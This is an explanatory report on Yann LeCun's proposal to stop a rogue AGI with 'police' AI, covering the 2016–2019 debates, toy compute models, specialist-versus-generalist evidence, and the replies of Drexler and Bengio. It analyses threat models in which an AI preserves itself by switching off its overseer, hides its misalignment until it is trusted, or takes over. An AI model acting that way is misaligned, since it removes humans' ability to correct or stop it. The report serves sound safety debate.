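# Yann LeCun's proposal to stop rogue AI with specialized "AI police"

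## What LeCun proposed in 2016 and 2019

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who long led AI research at Facebook, has argued since 2016 that people could defeat a dangerous AI by building a second one whose only purpose is to destroy it. He argues that the second AI would win if it had as much computing power as its target, because it could devote itself to that single task while the target has many. In 2019 he compared such machines to police, and "police AI" can serve as a name for every version of the idea.

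LeCun proposed using narrow "police" AI to stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has gone rogue. A narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess, while an AGI could do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. An AGI has gone rogue when it acts against the intentions of its developers and users and outside human control.

Researchers who worry that an AGI could go rogue without anyone intending it usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gain power, since it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of a standard AI textbook, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. He gave his most precise version of the example in a 2019 Facebook thread, which Ben Pace copied to the AI Alignment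 Forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance partly determines the results, and the agent collects rewards. Russell's agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

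Suppose delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, and p is the probability that the human switches the agent off before it delivers. Leaving the human alone gives an expected reward of 1 − p, and pressing the button gives 1. For any p above zero, the best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the agent hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. This assumes that pressing the button carries no penalty. If it reduced the expected reward by c, the agent would do better to press only when p was larger than c.

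### The Facebook post of February 2016

LeCun set out the idea in a Facebook post enclosed in mock formatting tags reading "not being really serious". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. In the post, LeCun called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and, if it could happen at all, decades away. He wrote that building a machine that took over the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

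He then offered a plan to reassure people who were worried. He noted that engineers could already build machines that outdid people in narrow domains, such as a $30 toy that could win at chess and systems that could recognize obscure plants or pick out one face among millions. Nobody knew how to build an AGI. If someone did build one and designed it to be "malevolent and unstoppable", his answer was to build a narrow AI whose only expertise was destroying it. Assuming that both machines had the same computing resources, LeCun concluded that the narrow AI would win, because it would put all of its resources into the attack while the AGI would have to spend some on taking over the world.

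This argument depends on the AGI dividing its effort. If each machine has compute C and the AGI spends a share s of its own on conquest, it has (1 − s)C left to defend itself against an attacker using all of C. The attacker's only advantage is the sC that the AGI spends on conquest. An AGI that postponed conquest until it had dealt with the attacker would reduce s to zero and remove that advantage. The argument also assumes that compute is at least as effective in attack as in defense.

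Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), published his reply on February 13, 2016. LeCun had expressed serious doubts about AI risk before, so Muehlhauser assumed that the joking tags applied only to the duel between narrow AI and AGI. He therefore answered only the rest of the post.

He agreed with LeCun on timing, and said that he and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had been saying the same all along. But he objected to the word "malevolent". He said he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI, and that the worry was about instrumental goals that harm people incidentally. He quoted Russell's account of how that happens. If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables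 to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The objection weakens LeCun's description of the rogue AI more than his plan for stopping it. An AGI that pursued profit without malice would still have to divide its compute between making money and defending itself. But because its harm would be a side effect of an ordinary goal, it would be harder to recognize as an enemy than a machine built to be evil, and people may not know when to deploy the police AI.

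### The debate of September 2019

LeCun returned to the idea three years later, without the joking tags, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with Zador. Scientific American published it on September 26, 2019. Zador is a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun was by then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University. Zador and LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't set them. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, but AI systems never went through natural selection and can serve whatever goals people set. One of their examples was the orangutan, which is highly intelligent and largely solitary, and whose females are not interested in dominance.

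The article does not mention police AI. The idea came up in the comments after LeCun posted a link on Facebook. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that power and survival help with almost any goal, so that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown for the sake of the money. Russell added the coffee robot. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep neural networks, asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point. LeCun replied with five safeguards:

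1. The robot's self-preservation ends with its task. Once it has brought the coffee, people can turn it off.
2. Designers would put safeguard terms into the objective, the quantity that the machine maximizes. To give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without them would be "unbelievably stupid".
3. Designers would keep a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behavior appeared, much as education and laws reshape what people pursue.
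4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs expose it to physical attack. A virus has far less intelligence than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built for the sole purpose of neutralizing the evil super-intelligent one, would "win every time", on the condition that it had "similar amounts of computing resources". The reason he gave was that "specialized machines always beat general ones".

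The first safeguard does not cover Olds's stock trader, whose task has no end, so LeCun's case for that example rests on the second and third. The fifth safeguard is the police AI, and LeCun's argument for it had changed since 2016. The earlier argument, that an AGI's effort would be divided, fails if the AGI drops everything else to defend itself. The new argument still applies in that case because it treats generality itself as the handicap, but it holds only if specialized machines always beat general ones.

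LeCun stated the same idea a little more cautiously in another exchange in the thread, which appears in Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. A commenter had said that nobody could predict the behavior of an intelligence far beyond that of all humanity. LeCun answered that a virus cannot predict a person's behavior either. He said people could build another system, with the same resources, "whose only purpose will be to disable the first one", and it would "almost certainly succeed" for the same reason that a virus can kill. The comparison does not fit well with his condition of equal compute, because a virus kills without matching its host in anything. It supports the fourth safeguard, that powerful systems have weak points, better than the fifth.

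LeCun did not expect anyone to need the police AI. He told Russell that "simple terms in the objective" would easily avoid the dangerous behavior. His list of "escalating solutions" was meant to prevent a catastrophe in the unlikely event that those terms failed. He added that nobody builds cars without brakes, echoing the 2016 post.

Much of the thread was therefore about how often the brakes would fail. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, sided with LeCun in asking why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Richard Mallah answered that an objective would need more caveats than designers could write in, and that commercial pressure pushes companies to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said people build machines that don't share human values all the time, citing social media software that maximizes clicks.

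LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He thought this was how objectives ought to work, with people correcting problems as they surface. Russell thought it proved his own case, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both had a point, and the episode doesn't settle their disagreement. A police AI would matter only against a system that could resist correction, and Facebook could change the objective because its software had no means of resisting. LeCun himself said in the thread that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous.

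### From protector robots to police

Zador had meanwhile proposed his own kind of defender. He denied that switching off the human was the robot's best plan. An omnipotent robot would have countless equally good ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. A robot with limited powers would take a considerable risk by killing people. Humans might retaliate, or they might build "protector robots" whose sole aim was to prevent other robots from killing people, and which would presumably be at least as well armed as the coffee robot. In Russell's model, this amounts to raising c, the penalty for pressing the button, until it exceeds p. Zador's protectors work by deterrence, so they succeed if the coffee robot never attacks, whereas LeCun's second machine has to fight and win. Deterrence also requires the rogue AI to know about the defenders and expect to lose, which LeCun's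 version does not.

Russell answered that switching off the human was optimal in the model as he had defined it. He called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying, although I suppose the NRA would approve", referring to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Zador later argued that if the task is to find two numbers that add up to 4, then 642 and −638 will do, but nobody would call that a natural solution. He thought the killer coffee robot was the same sort of solution.

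Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical treatment of instrumental convergence when the debate took place, wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he thought the whole debate was confused. In his view, the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and what people believe about the agent's likely objective. Russell had shown that seeking power can be optimal in one small model, and Zador had asserted that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are vanishingly rare. Neither offered a way to measure how common such scenarios are, and how often anyone would need a defender depends on that.

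Bengio had summarized the positions shortly before Zador offered his equation. He described the defenders as "defensive military robots" for killing AIs that had gone rogue through misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what people want from it. Russell had not explained his NRA remark, so Bengio suggested a reason for it, which was that armed defenders might leave people worse off because they could be misaligned too. Bengio's explanation became a central objection to police AI. He also suspected that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9 percent chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential.

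LeCun objected to the word "military". He wrote that the defenders were "akin to the police" and that their "jurisdiction" would cover only AI systems, never humans. That narrows what people would ask of a police AI, but it does not answer Bengio's point. Designers would also have to specify the jurisdiction correctly, and a misaligned defender is by definition one that does not pursue what they wanted. LeCun added that they were all "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI of real intelligence.

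Just before this, LeCun had suggested another use of AI against AI. Bengio had granted that people have much more control over machines than over other people, since they can design a machine's objective. But he could not rule out that some future AI would surpass human intellect in ways that defeated attempts to give it a safe objective. LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, engineers train two neural networks against each other. The generator produces images of faces, for example, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Engineers use the discriminator's output to train the generator, so the discriminator in effect supplies the generator's objective. An overseer of this kind would act earlier than a police AI, by shaping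 a system's objective before the system has done any harm.

Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. He gave a second example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In the "actor-critic" method, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out. Because the critic's estimates are biased, engineers use them only as a baseline to make learning less noisy, not as the objective. Similarly, if engineers freeze a GAN's discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator converges on a single type of output unless they add a term that rewards variety. An AI that set another AI's objective would presumably have to keep learning too, or the second system would settle on whatever the first overrated. Bengio did not rule the idea out, but he thought it needed a great deal more research.

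### A single check or a standing police order

Commenters in the thread on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, disagreed about the scale of LeCun's proposal. One took the fifth safeguard to mean a specialized AI that checks a single other AI, and would have been surprised if LeCun meant to stabilize the whole world. Another thought it was closer to a strategy Bostrom discusses, in which the first goal is a system that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. This commenter cited LeCun's remark about police and imagined something fairly mild, like today's international policing, which criminals find moderately difficult to evade.

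LeCun's words support both readings. In the 2016 post and the fifth safeguard, people build the second machine in response to a particular first one, which suggests the single check. The word "police" suggests the other reading, because police are on duty before anyone commits a crime and have authority over everyone in their territory.

A single check would work only if somebody noticed the rogue AI, still had as much compute as it did, and finished building the defender before the rogue AI used its head start to gather more. A standing police order would avoid the delay of building a defender, but somebody would have to run it, pay for its compute and give it lasting powers over every other AI system. Bengio's worry about misaligned defenders would then apply to a permanent institution.

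## Do specialized machines beat general ones?

LeCun's 2016 argument relies on the rogue AI dividing its effort, while his 2019 argument relies on specialized machines beating general ones. Either claim could be true without the other. A rogue AI that used only half its compute for fighting could still win if it fought well enough, and one that used all its compute for fighting could still lose to a more efficient specialized one.

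### What divided effort costs the rogue AI

LeCun gave no numbers in his 2016 argument, so the ones in this toy model are this report's own. A police AI and a rogue AI each have 100 units of compute. The police AI spends all 100 on attack, while the rogue AI spends 40 on self-defense and 60 on its other aims. If a unit is equally effective for both sides, the police AI wins, 100 to 40.

Now suppose the rogue AI has k times as much compute as the police AI, and each unit it spends on defense cancels e units of attack. If it still devotes 40 percent of its compute to defense, that defense is worth 40 × k × e. The rogue AI survives when this exceeds 100, which means

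k × e > 100 / 40 = 2.5.

A rogue AI with twice the compute of the AI police would survive if each unit of its defense cancelled more than 1.25 units of attack. With equal compute, each unit of defense would have to cancel more than 2.5 units of attack.

That margin shrinks if the rogue AI changes how it uses its compute. It also shrinks if the police AI has to protect itself, since the rogue AI can fight back. The table gives the value of k × e above which the rogue AI survives.

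| Rogue AI's share of compute spent on defense | Police AI attacks with all 100 units | Police AI keeps 30 units to protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.7 |

A threatened rogue AI has every reason to stop dividing its compute, which puts it in the bottom row. There, equal compute and equal effectiveness produce a draw, and any small advantage for the rogue AI saves it. A police AI that attacked without warning might reach the rogue AI while its compute was still divided, but the police could not rely on surprise for long.

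LeCun could reply that a draw is enough. An AGI that uses all its resources to survive has none left for conquest, so the police AI would protect people even if it never destroyed its target. This is a fair point, though the draw would last only until the rogue AI found more compute.

In this model, LeCun's 2019 argument that the specialized machine wins "every time" holds at equal compute only if e is always below 1. If specialization made each unit of attack worth two units of a generalist's defense, e would be 0.5, and a rogue AI that used all its compute for defense would need more than twice the police AI's compute to survive.

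### The argument for specialization

A commenter on LessWrong raised two objections to the 2019 claim. The commenter argued that if people can build a second machine that beats the first, they must have some resource that they didn't fully give to the first, and it was unclear what that resource was. The commenter also doubted that the rule applied to AGI, and guessed that LeCun had image classifiers in mind. If engineers train a network of fixed size to recognize cats and then dogs too, they can expect it to get worse at cats.

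The specialized machine could have an advantage even with the same compute as the general one, because it uses none of that compute on unrelated abilities. Its builders might also know more than the general machine's builders did, because they could study the machine they wanted to stop. But if specialization is the main advantage, this argument works only if AGI behaves like the cat classifier.

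In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field and that even human intelligence is a bundle of specialized abilities that evolution favored. They reason that if a machine spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a machine that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform it. They connect this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem.

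They add two more practical reasons for specializing. Training a model on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for space in the model or pull its training in conflicting directions, as in the commenter's example of the cats and dogs. Planning is also intractable in the worst case, but a specialist can avoid the worst cases by handling fewer kinds of situations. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein structures.

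The step about infinitely many tasks proves little about a rogue AGI, which needs only the long but finite list of abilities that people have. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They may be right about people, but it doesn't follow that a broad machine must lose to a narrow one at any particular task.

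Negative transfer is more relevant, but Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. They also concede that a broad system might match a specialist if it developed specialized parts of its own. Some models already do this by sending each query to a different subset of their parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training). A rogue AGI built like this could contain its own specialist in self-defense.

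The paper therefore supports a weaker claim than the one LeCun made in 2019. It says that concentration "typically", not always, brings larger gains, and that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry is "highly unlikely" to beat a specialist at either. It also denies that generality is bad and does not discuss AI systems fighting each other.

Achieving the paper's alternative to AGI would make a police AI's job harder. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is an AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how fast it learns. A rogue AI of this kind could start a fight as a novice and become a specialist in fighting the police AI before the fight ended.

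### Specialists and generalists in practice

LeCun's best evidence comes from chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several language models play 32 games each against a set of eight chess engines. They rated the results on the Elo scale of the chess site Lichess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Google's general-purpose Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2,071. The researchers' own model, Queen, joins a specialized chess network to a small language model so that it can explain its moves. It scored 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730.

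The chess network is even stronger when it plays alone. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the paper rates it at 2,987, which implies that it would take about 99 percent of the points against Gemini. The network has only 240 million parameters, and Queen has about 4 billion, roughly a thousandth as many as the frontier models it beat. LeCun asked only for equal resources, and in chess the specialist wins with far fewer. Breadth also reduced playing strength, since Queen plays 290 points below the network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language.

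But Queen lost its lead when the task became broader. The researchers used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade how well each model's explanations used chess concepts and avoided false statements. It gave Queen 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol may have favored its own explanations, but that wouldn't account for Gemini's lead over Queen.

General models are also improving quickly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) found that, of the models they rated, only OpenAI's o3 at its low setting played better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated about 611. Less than a year later, Gemini-3.1-Pro was within 270 points of the median FIDE master (two ranks below grandmaster). The two results can't be compared by subtracting ratings, because Chess.com and Lichess use different scales.

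AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, supports both sides. The same learning algorithm reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In chess, this general method surpassed the strongest engines of the time, which relied on specialized rules that experts had written by hand. However, DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the version that won at chess was a specialist. A police AI's builders could also combine a general method with narrow training, but a rogue AI could do the same to get better at defending itself.

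Weather forecasting is a more recent success for narrow AI. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that by September the model had predicted the paths of that year's storms better than every other publicly available model and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore near Destin, Florida (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

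This shows how good a narrow AI can be, but it is weak evidence that specialists beat generalists, because DeepMind's model was compared with human forecasters and other weather models, which are also specialists. A rogue AI might also study predictions of its behavior and act to prove them wrong, which a hurricane can't do.

The evidence closest to a police AI's work comes from hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model that anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results of the company's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

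| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |

The specialized material accounted for 9.5 percentage points of the improvement over K3. The other 47.7 points, about five-sixths of the total, came without it. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. This training covered hundreds of domains at once and included a lot of programming. Finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it, so broad training seems to have helped a narrow ability here.

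The comparison has limits. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it may have kept what K3 had learned about cyberattacks. Moonshot also didn't enter a model built only for hacking, which might have scored higher than 90.5 percent. Even so, the result counts against applying the lesson of chess to cybersecurity, because the advantage from specialized training was fairly small compared with the gain from a better general model.

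### Is catching a rogue AI a narrow task?

Chess has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an agreed way to win. A police AI would have to find every copy of its target, distinguish the target's network traffic from everyone else's, exploit flaws in unfamiliar software and detect deception, all without shutting down hospitals and banks. The rogue AI could also switch to whichever tactics the police AI handled worst. A machine that could cope with all of this might have to be an AGI itself. It would then lose the advantage of specialization, and Bengio's worry that the defender could be misaligned would apply to a system as capable as the one it was hunting.

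*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that strength in one kind of contest carries over poorly to another. Leading general models played chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a party game in which the villagers must work out through discussion which players are secretly werewolves. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, while GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth at chess. Success against one opponent was also a poor guide to success against others. At poker, Grok 4 won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most lopsided result in the tournament, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

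A rogue AGI would probably have weak spots too, and a specialized AI built to exploit one of them might do very well. But the police AI's builders would have to guess the right weak spot in advance, and a defender trained against one rogue AI could do badly against the next.

A generalist can also make specialists. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined chess engines that general-purpose coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best, written in Java, played at about 2,096 Elo. That is far below the top engines, but a chatbot could download a stronger engine for free instead of writing one. LeCun's rule compares a specialist with a generalist working alone, but a rogue AGI with internet access could use specialists too.

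LeCun could answer that a police force can have many specialists. For science and medicine, Goldfeder and colleagues similarly recommend building the strongest specialists available and combining them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". One police AI could search for copies of the rogue AI, another look for flaws in its software, and a third cut off its access to data centers. This would probably work well against tactics the designers had foreseen. Against a new tactic, somebody or something would have to work out what was happening and decide which specialist to send. That job needs general intelligence, which people could provide if they were fast enough.

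In 2019 LeCun asked for a machine with a single purpose, which could still have broad abilities. A police AI like that could adapt to a rogue AI's tactics and would keep the advantage of undivided effort that LeCun claimed in 2016, but it would give up the advantage of specialization that he claimed in 2019. In the toy model, e would then be close to 1, and with equal compute the police AI would be likely to win only while the rogue AI used some of its compute for something other than its own defense.

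## LeCun's later argument that good AI will defeat bad AI

By 2024 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which let anyone download its Llama language models. Critics said this would also give powerful AI to people who wanted to misuse it. In two interviews that year, LeCun answered that defenders would have better AI. He no longer said that the defending AI had to be narrow.

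### Smarter defenders instead of specialized ones

TIME interviewed LeCun on January 26, 2024, and published the interview in February. The interviewer asked why he was sure that AI wouldn't give attackers an advantage over defenders. LeCun cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which he said had found that the AI systems of the time didn't make it easier to devise bioweapons. He called future systems "a different story". He said people could either try to keep them secret and hope the "bad guys" never got hold of them, or open them up as widely as possible so that progress was fast and the bad guys always trailed behind. LeCun favored openness and summed up the result as "my good AI against your bad AI".

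He gave the same answer when the interviewer asked about someone who deliberately programs an AI to dominate. He said that "smarter, good AIs" would act like police or armies and take down an AI that behaved badly, whether by design or by mistake. In 2019 he had insisted that the defenders were police and not an army.

In the second interview, from March 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun said that many teams would build AI and that some would make it safe and controllable. If another team's system went rogue, people could use the good ones against it, which he described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He also said that if Vladimir Putin had an AI that tried to talk every American into voting his way, it would reach only their AI assistants. Each assistant would be at least as smart as Putin's AI and would discard its messages like a spam filter,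 so the owner would never see them.

| Version | Why the defender wins | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The AGI divides its effort | Equal compute, and an AGI that keeps pursuing its other aims |
| 2019 | Specialized machines beat general ones | Equal compute, and a rule that holds for AGI |
| 2024 | Good AI is smarter and comes from many teams | A lead that good AI never loses |

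The 2024 version avoids the problems with specialization. In the toy model above, a rogue AI that uses all its compute for defense survives if k × e is greater than 1. If the police AI has twice as much compute as the rogue AI, k is 0.5, so the rogue AI survives only if each unit of its defense cancels more than two units of attack. With a large enough advantage in compute, even an inefficient, general-purpose police AI could defeat the rogue AI.

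Openness makes that lead harder to explain, though, because when a company publishes its best model, the bad guys get it on the same day as everyone else. The good guys would need some other advantage, such as more compute, more people or newer, unpublished models. LeCun expects openness to speed up progress, but faster progress helps the good guys only if they can use it better than the bad guys can.

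The spam filter is a more modest idea, since it needs only an assistant as smart as the attacker. LeCun had some evidence that this kind of defense works. He has said that recent progress in AI was what made it possible for Meta's systems to detect hate speech in all the world's languages. But Meta controls the network that carries the posts, and it can survive missing some hate speech. A personal assistant couldn't stop a rogue AI from attacking a power grid. Fridman suggested that the scheme also assumes no AI gets far enough ahead to fool the assistants. LeCun replied that every advance in history had met with a countermeasure, as each side adapted to the other.

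### Police without a monopoly on force

TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. The police have a legal monopoly on force, he said, but many other people have "insanely powerful weapons". When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI was.

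The reply has some merit. Police can work in a country full of guns as long as they can bring more force than any one offender, and police AI might be able to do the same. But society might not survive the first rogue AI that succeeds, whereas it does survive the shootings that police fail to prevent.

The gun comparison also raises the question of who has authority, because "My good AI against your bad AI" describes two private owners, each of whom may think the other has the bad one. That sounds more like armed citizens than police. Russell's 2019 joke about the NRA fits this version better than it fitted Zador's protector robots.

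### Who counts as good?

Hinton disputes LeCun's confidence about who the good guys are. Apocrypha's *Geoffrey Hinton vs Yann LeCun* (2025), a video that went up on YouTube on June 1, 2025, combines undated interviews with the two men. Hinton describes LeCun's view as being that the good guys will always have more resources than the bad guys, and so can always use AI to control its misuse. He says they never resolved the argument, because he asked LeCun whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was a good guy, and LeCun said yes. Hinton disagreed, partly because Zuckerberg was "cozying up to Trump" and partly because of things that had happened at Meta. (A published transcript labels both men's answers as Hinton's, but the speaker who talks about "what we're working on" at Meta is clearly LeCun.)

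The joke's serious point is that if the side with more resources wins, a rich company or government with bad aims would have the best police AI and would call its opponents' systems rogue.

LeCun's interviews suggest the reply that nobody has to trust Zuckerberg in particular if everyone has access to AI and most people are good. He told Fridman that the concentration of power in proprietary AI worried him more than any other danger, and that he thought people were fundamentally good. But in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points out that the most advanced systems cost so much to train that very few organizations are likely to be able to build them. Those organizations, including Meta, would decide which models everyone else received.

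In the video, LeCun raises the possibility that a Hitler rather than a Roosevelt might have the better autonomous weapons. He answers that history has always depended on who has the better technology, so the good guys should do everything they can. This answer gives no reason to expect that they will win.

### Making the police safe

Bengio had warned in 2019 that the defenders could be misaligned too, and he developed the point in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023). He agreed that people could use AI against rogue AI, but said they would probably need safe and aligned AI first. If so, police AI can't substitute for solving alignment, because people would have to solve alignment before they could trust the police AI.

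LeCun's remark to Fridman about many teams suggests that somebody still has to solve alignment, but not every developer does. Suppose ten teams each build a powerful AI, each with an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, so there would almost certainly be at least one good AI to serve as police. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, so people would probably need the police AI.

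The argument is weakest in assuming that the teams are "independent". AI companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, and many teams build on the same open models. A flaw in a shared method could therefore affect both the police and the rogue AI. People would also have to know which teams had succeeded, but a misaligned AI might behave well until people put it in charge of security.

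LeCun conceded to Fridman that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are not controllable. He wanted to replace them with "objective-driven" AI, which would produce each answer by optimizing an objective that included guardrails. One guardrail would be to obey humans, and another to refuse if obeying meant hurting other humans. He didn't expect a mathematical proof that such a system was safe. Engineers would correct the guardrails as problems appeared, much as they spent decades making jet engines reliable.

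So by LeCun's account, nobody could build trustworthy police out of LLMs. He could reply that LLMs don't need policing, since he told TIME that they can't really reason or make new kinds of plans. That claim was easier to accept in 2024 than it is today, because LLMs can now exploit real software flaws, as in the test that Constantin reported. If LLMs become dangerous before objective-driven AI is ready, the police he proposes won't exist yet.

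### Drexler's well-prepared world

The most developed defense of a similar idea came independently of LeCun's 2024 interviews and before them, in Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that superintelligent agents with bad goals would not necessarily be able to take over a well-prepared world. He expected advanced AI to develop as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that perform particular tasks, including developing new services. This collection could become superintelligent before anyone built a single AGI agent, and people could use it to build strong defenses before a superintelligent opponent existed to interfere.

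Drexler proposed four measures:

1. AI systems would compete at designing attacks and defenses. Simulations would favor the attackers in kind but give the defenders far greater resources, so that designers could find defenses with a wide margin of safety.
2. People would deploy the resulting security systems before any threat appeared, with more equipment and compute than they should need.
3. Surveillance would set an upper limit on how much physical harm each untrustworthy actor could do.
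4. Security services would use ample resources to stop threats before they grew.

He based this on a distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". An AI that is brilliant at hacking by today's standards has a supercapability. It has a superpower, in Bostrom's sense, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilization combined. A rogue AI that appeared in a world already full of superintelligent security systems would have a supercapability but not a superpower. Drexler added that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, and he called such guarantees unhackable. However, these proofs cover only what the designers have modeled, and they don't stop attackers from tricking people.

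He also answered the objection that the AI police must be aligned. He said his plan did not assume that AGI alignment had been solved, because people could use AI services to design and carry out security policies without handing control to an AGI with goals of its own. This is a stronger answer than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on some team building a trustworthy AGI. But people would still have to coordinate the services, and faulty or badly managed services could do harm even without goals of their own.

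Drexler's plan gives the defenders something close to the monopoly on force that TIME's interviewer found missing from LeCun's. It relies on constant surveillance and, if the security measures are crude, strict limits on the physical resources people may have. LeCun proposed nothing comparable in either interview. Drexler hoped that better designs would need milder restrictions, and admitted that he hadn't explored the legal and constitutional questions the idea raised.

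The plan also depends on who gets ahead, because a lead big enough to guarantee that the AI police win could also let whoever controls them rule everyone else. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, a critic on LessWrong imagined that the United States had made a secret advance in the hardware that runs neural networks. Even if the software leaked, only the United States would have the machines to run it, and it could use its AI services to dominate other countries at fairly low risk. The scenario applies to LeCun's plan too, because publishing a model doesn't give anyone the chips to run it.

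Another difficulty is that companies already sell general-purpose agents, but no government has built anything like the security systems Drexler described, which he wanted in place before the agents.

### Bengio's replies

Bengio disagrees with LeCun more about openness than about police AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), he argued that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, they might not be able to prevent someone from building a rogue one, so police AI could still be useful. In the FAQ a month later, he accepted that a large and diverse set of safe AIs, about as intelligent as the rogue one, should help to counter it. He also suggested that an international organization might design a safe superhuman AI to protect people. But he wouldn't rely on this alone, and he didn't want the organization to publish the system's code or parameters.

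The FAQ also has a formula that helps to locate the disagreement. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- P<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- P<sub>B</sub>: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- P<sub>C</sub>: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
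- P<sub>D</sub>: if either of those things happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

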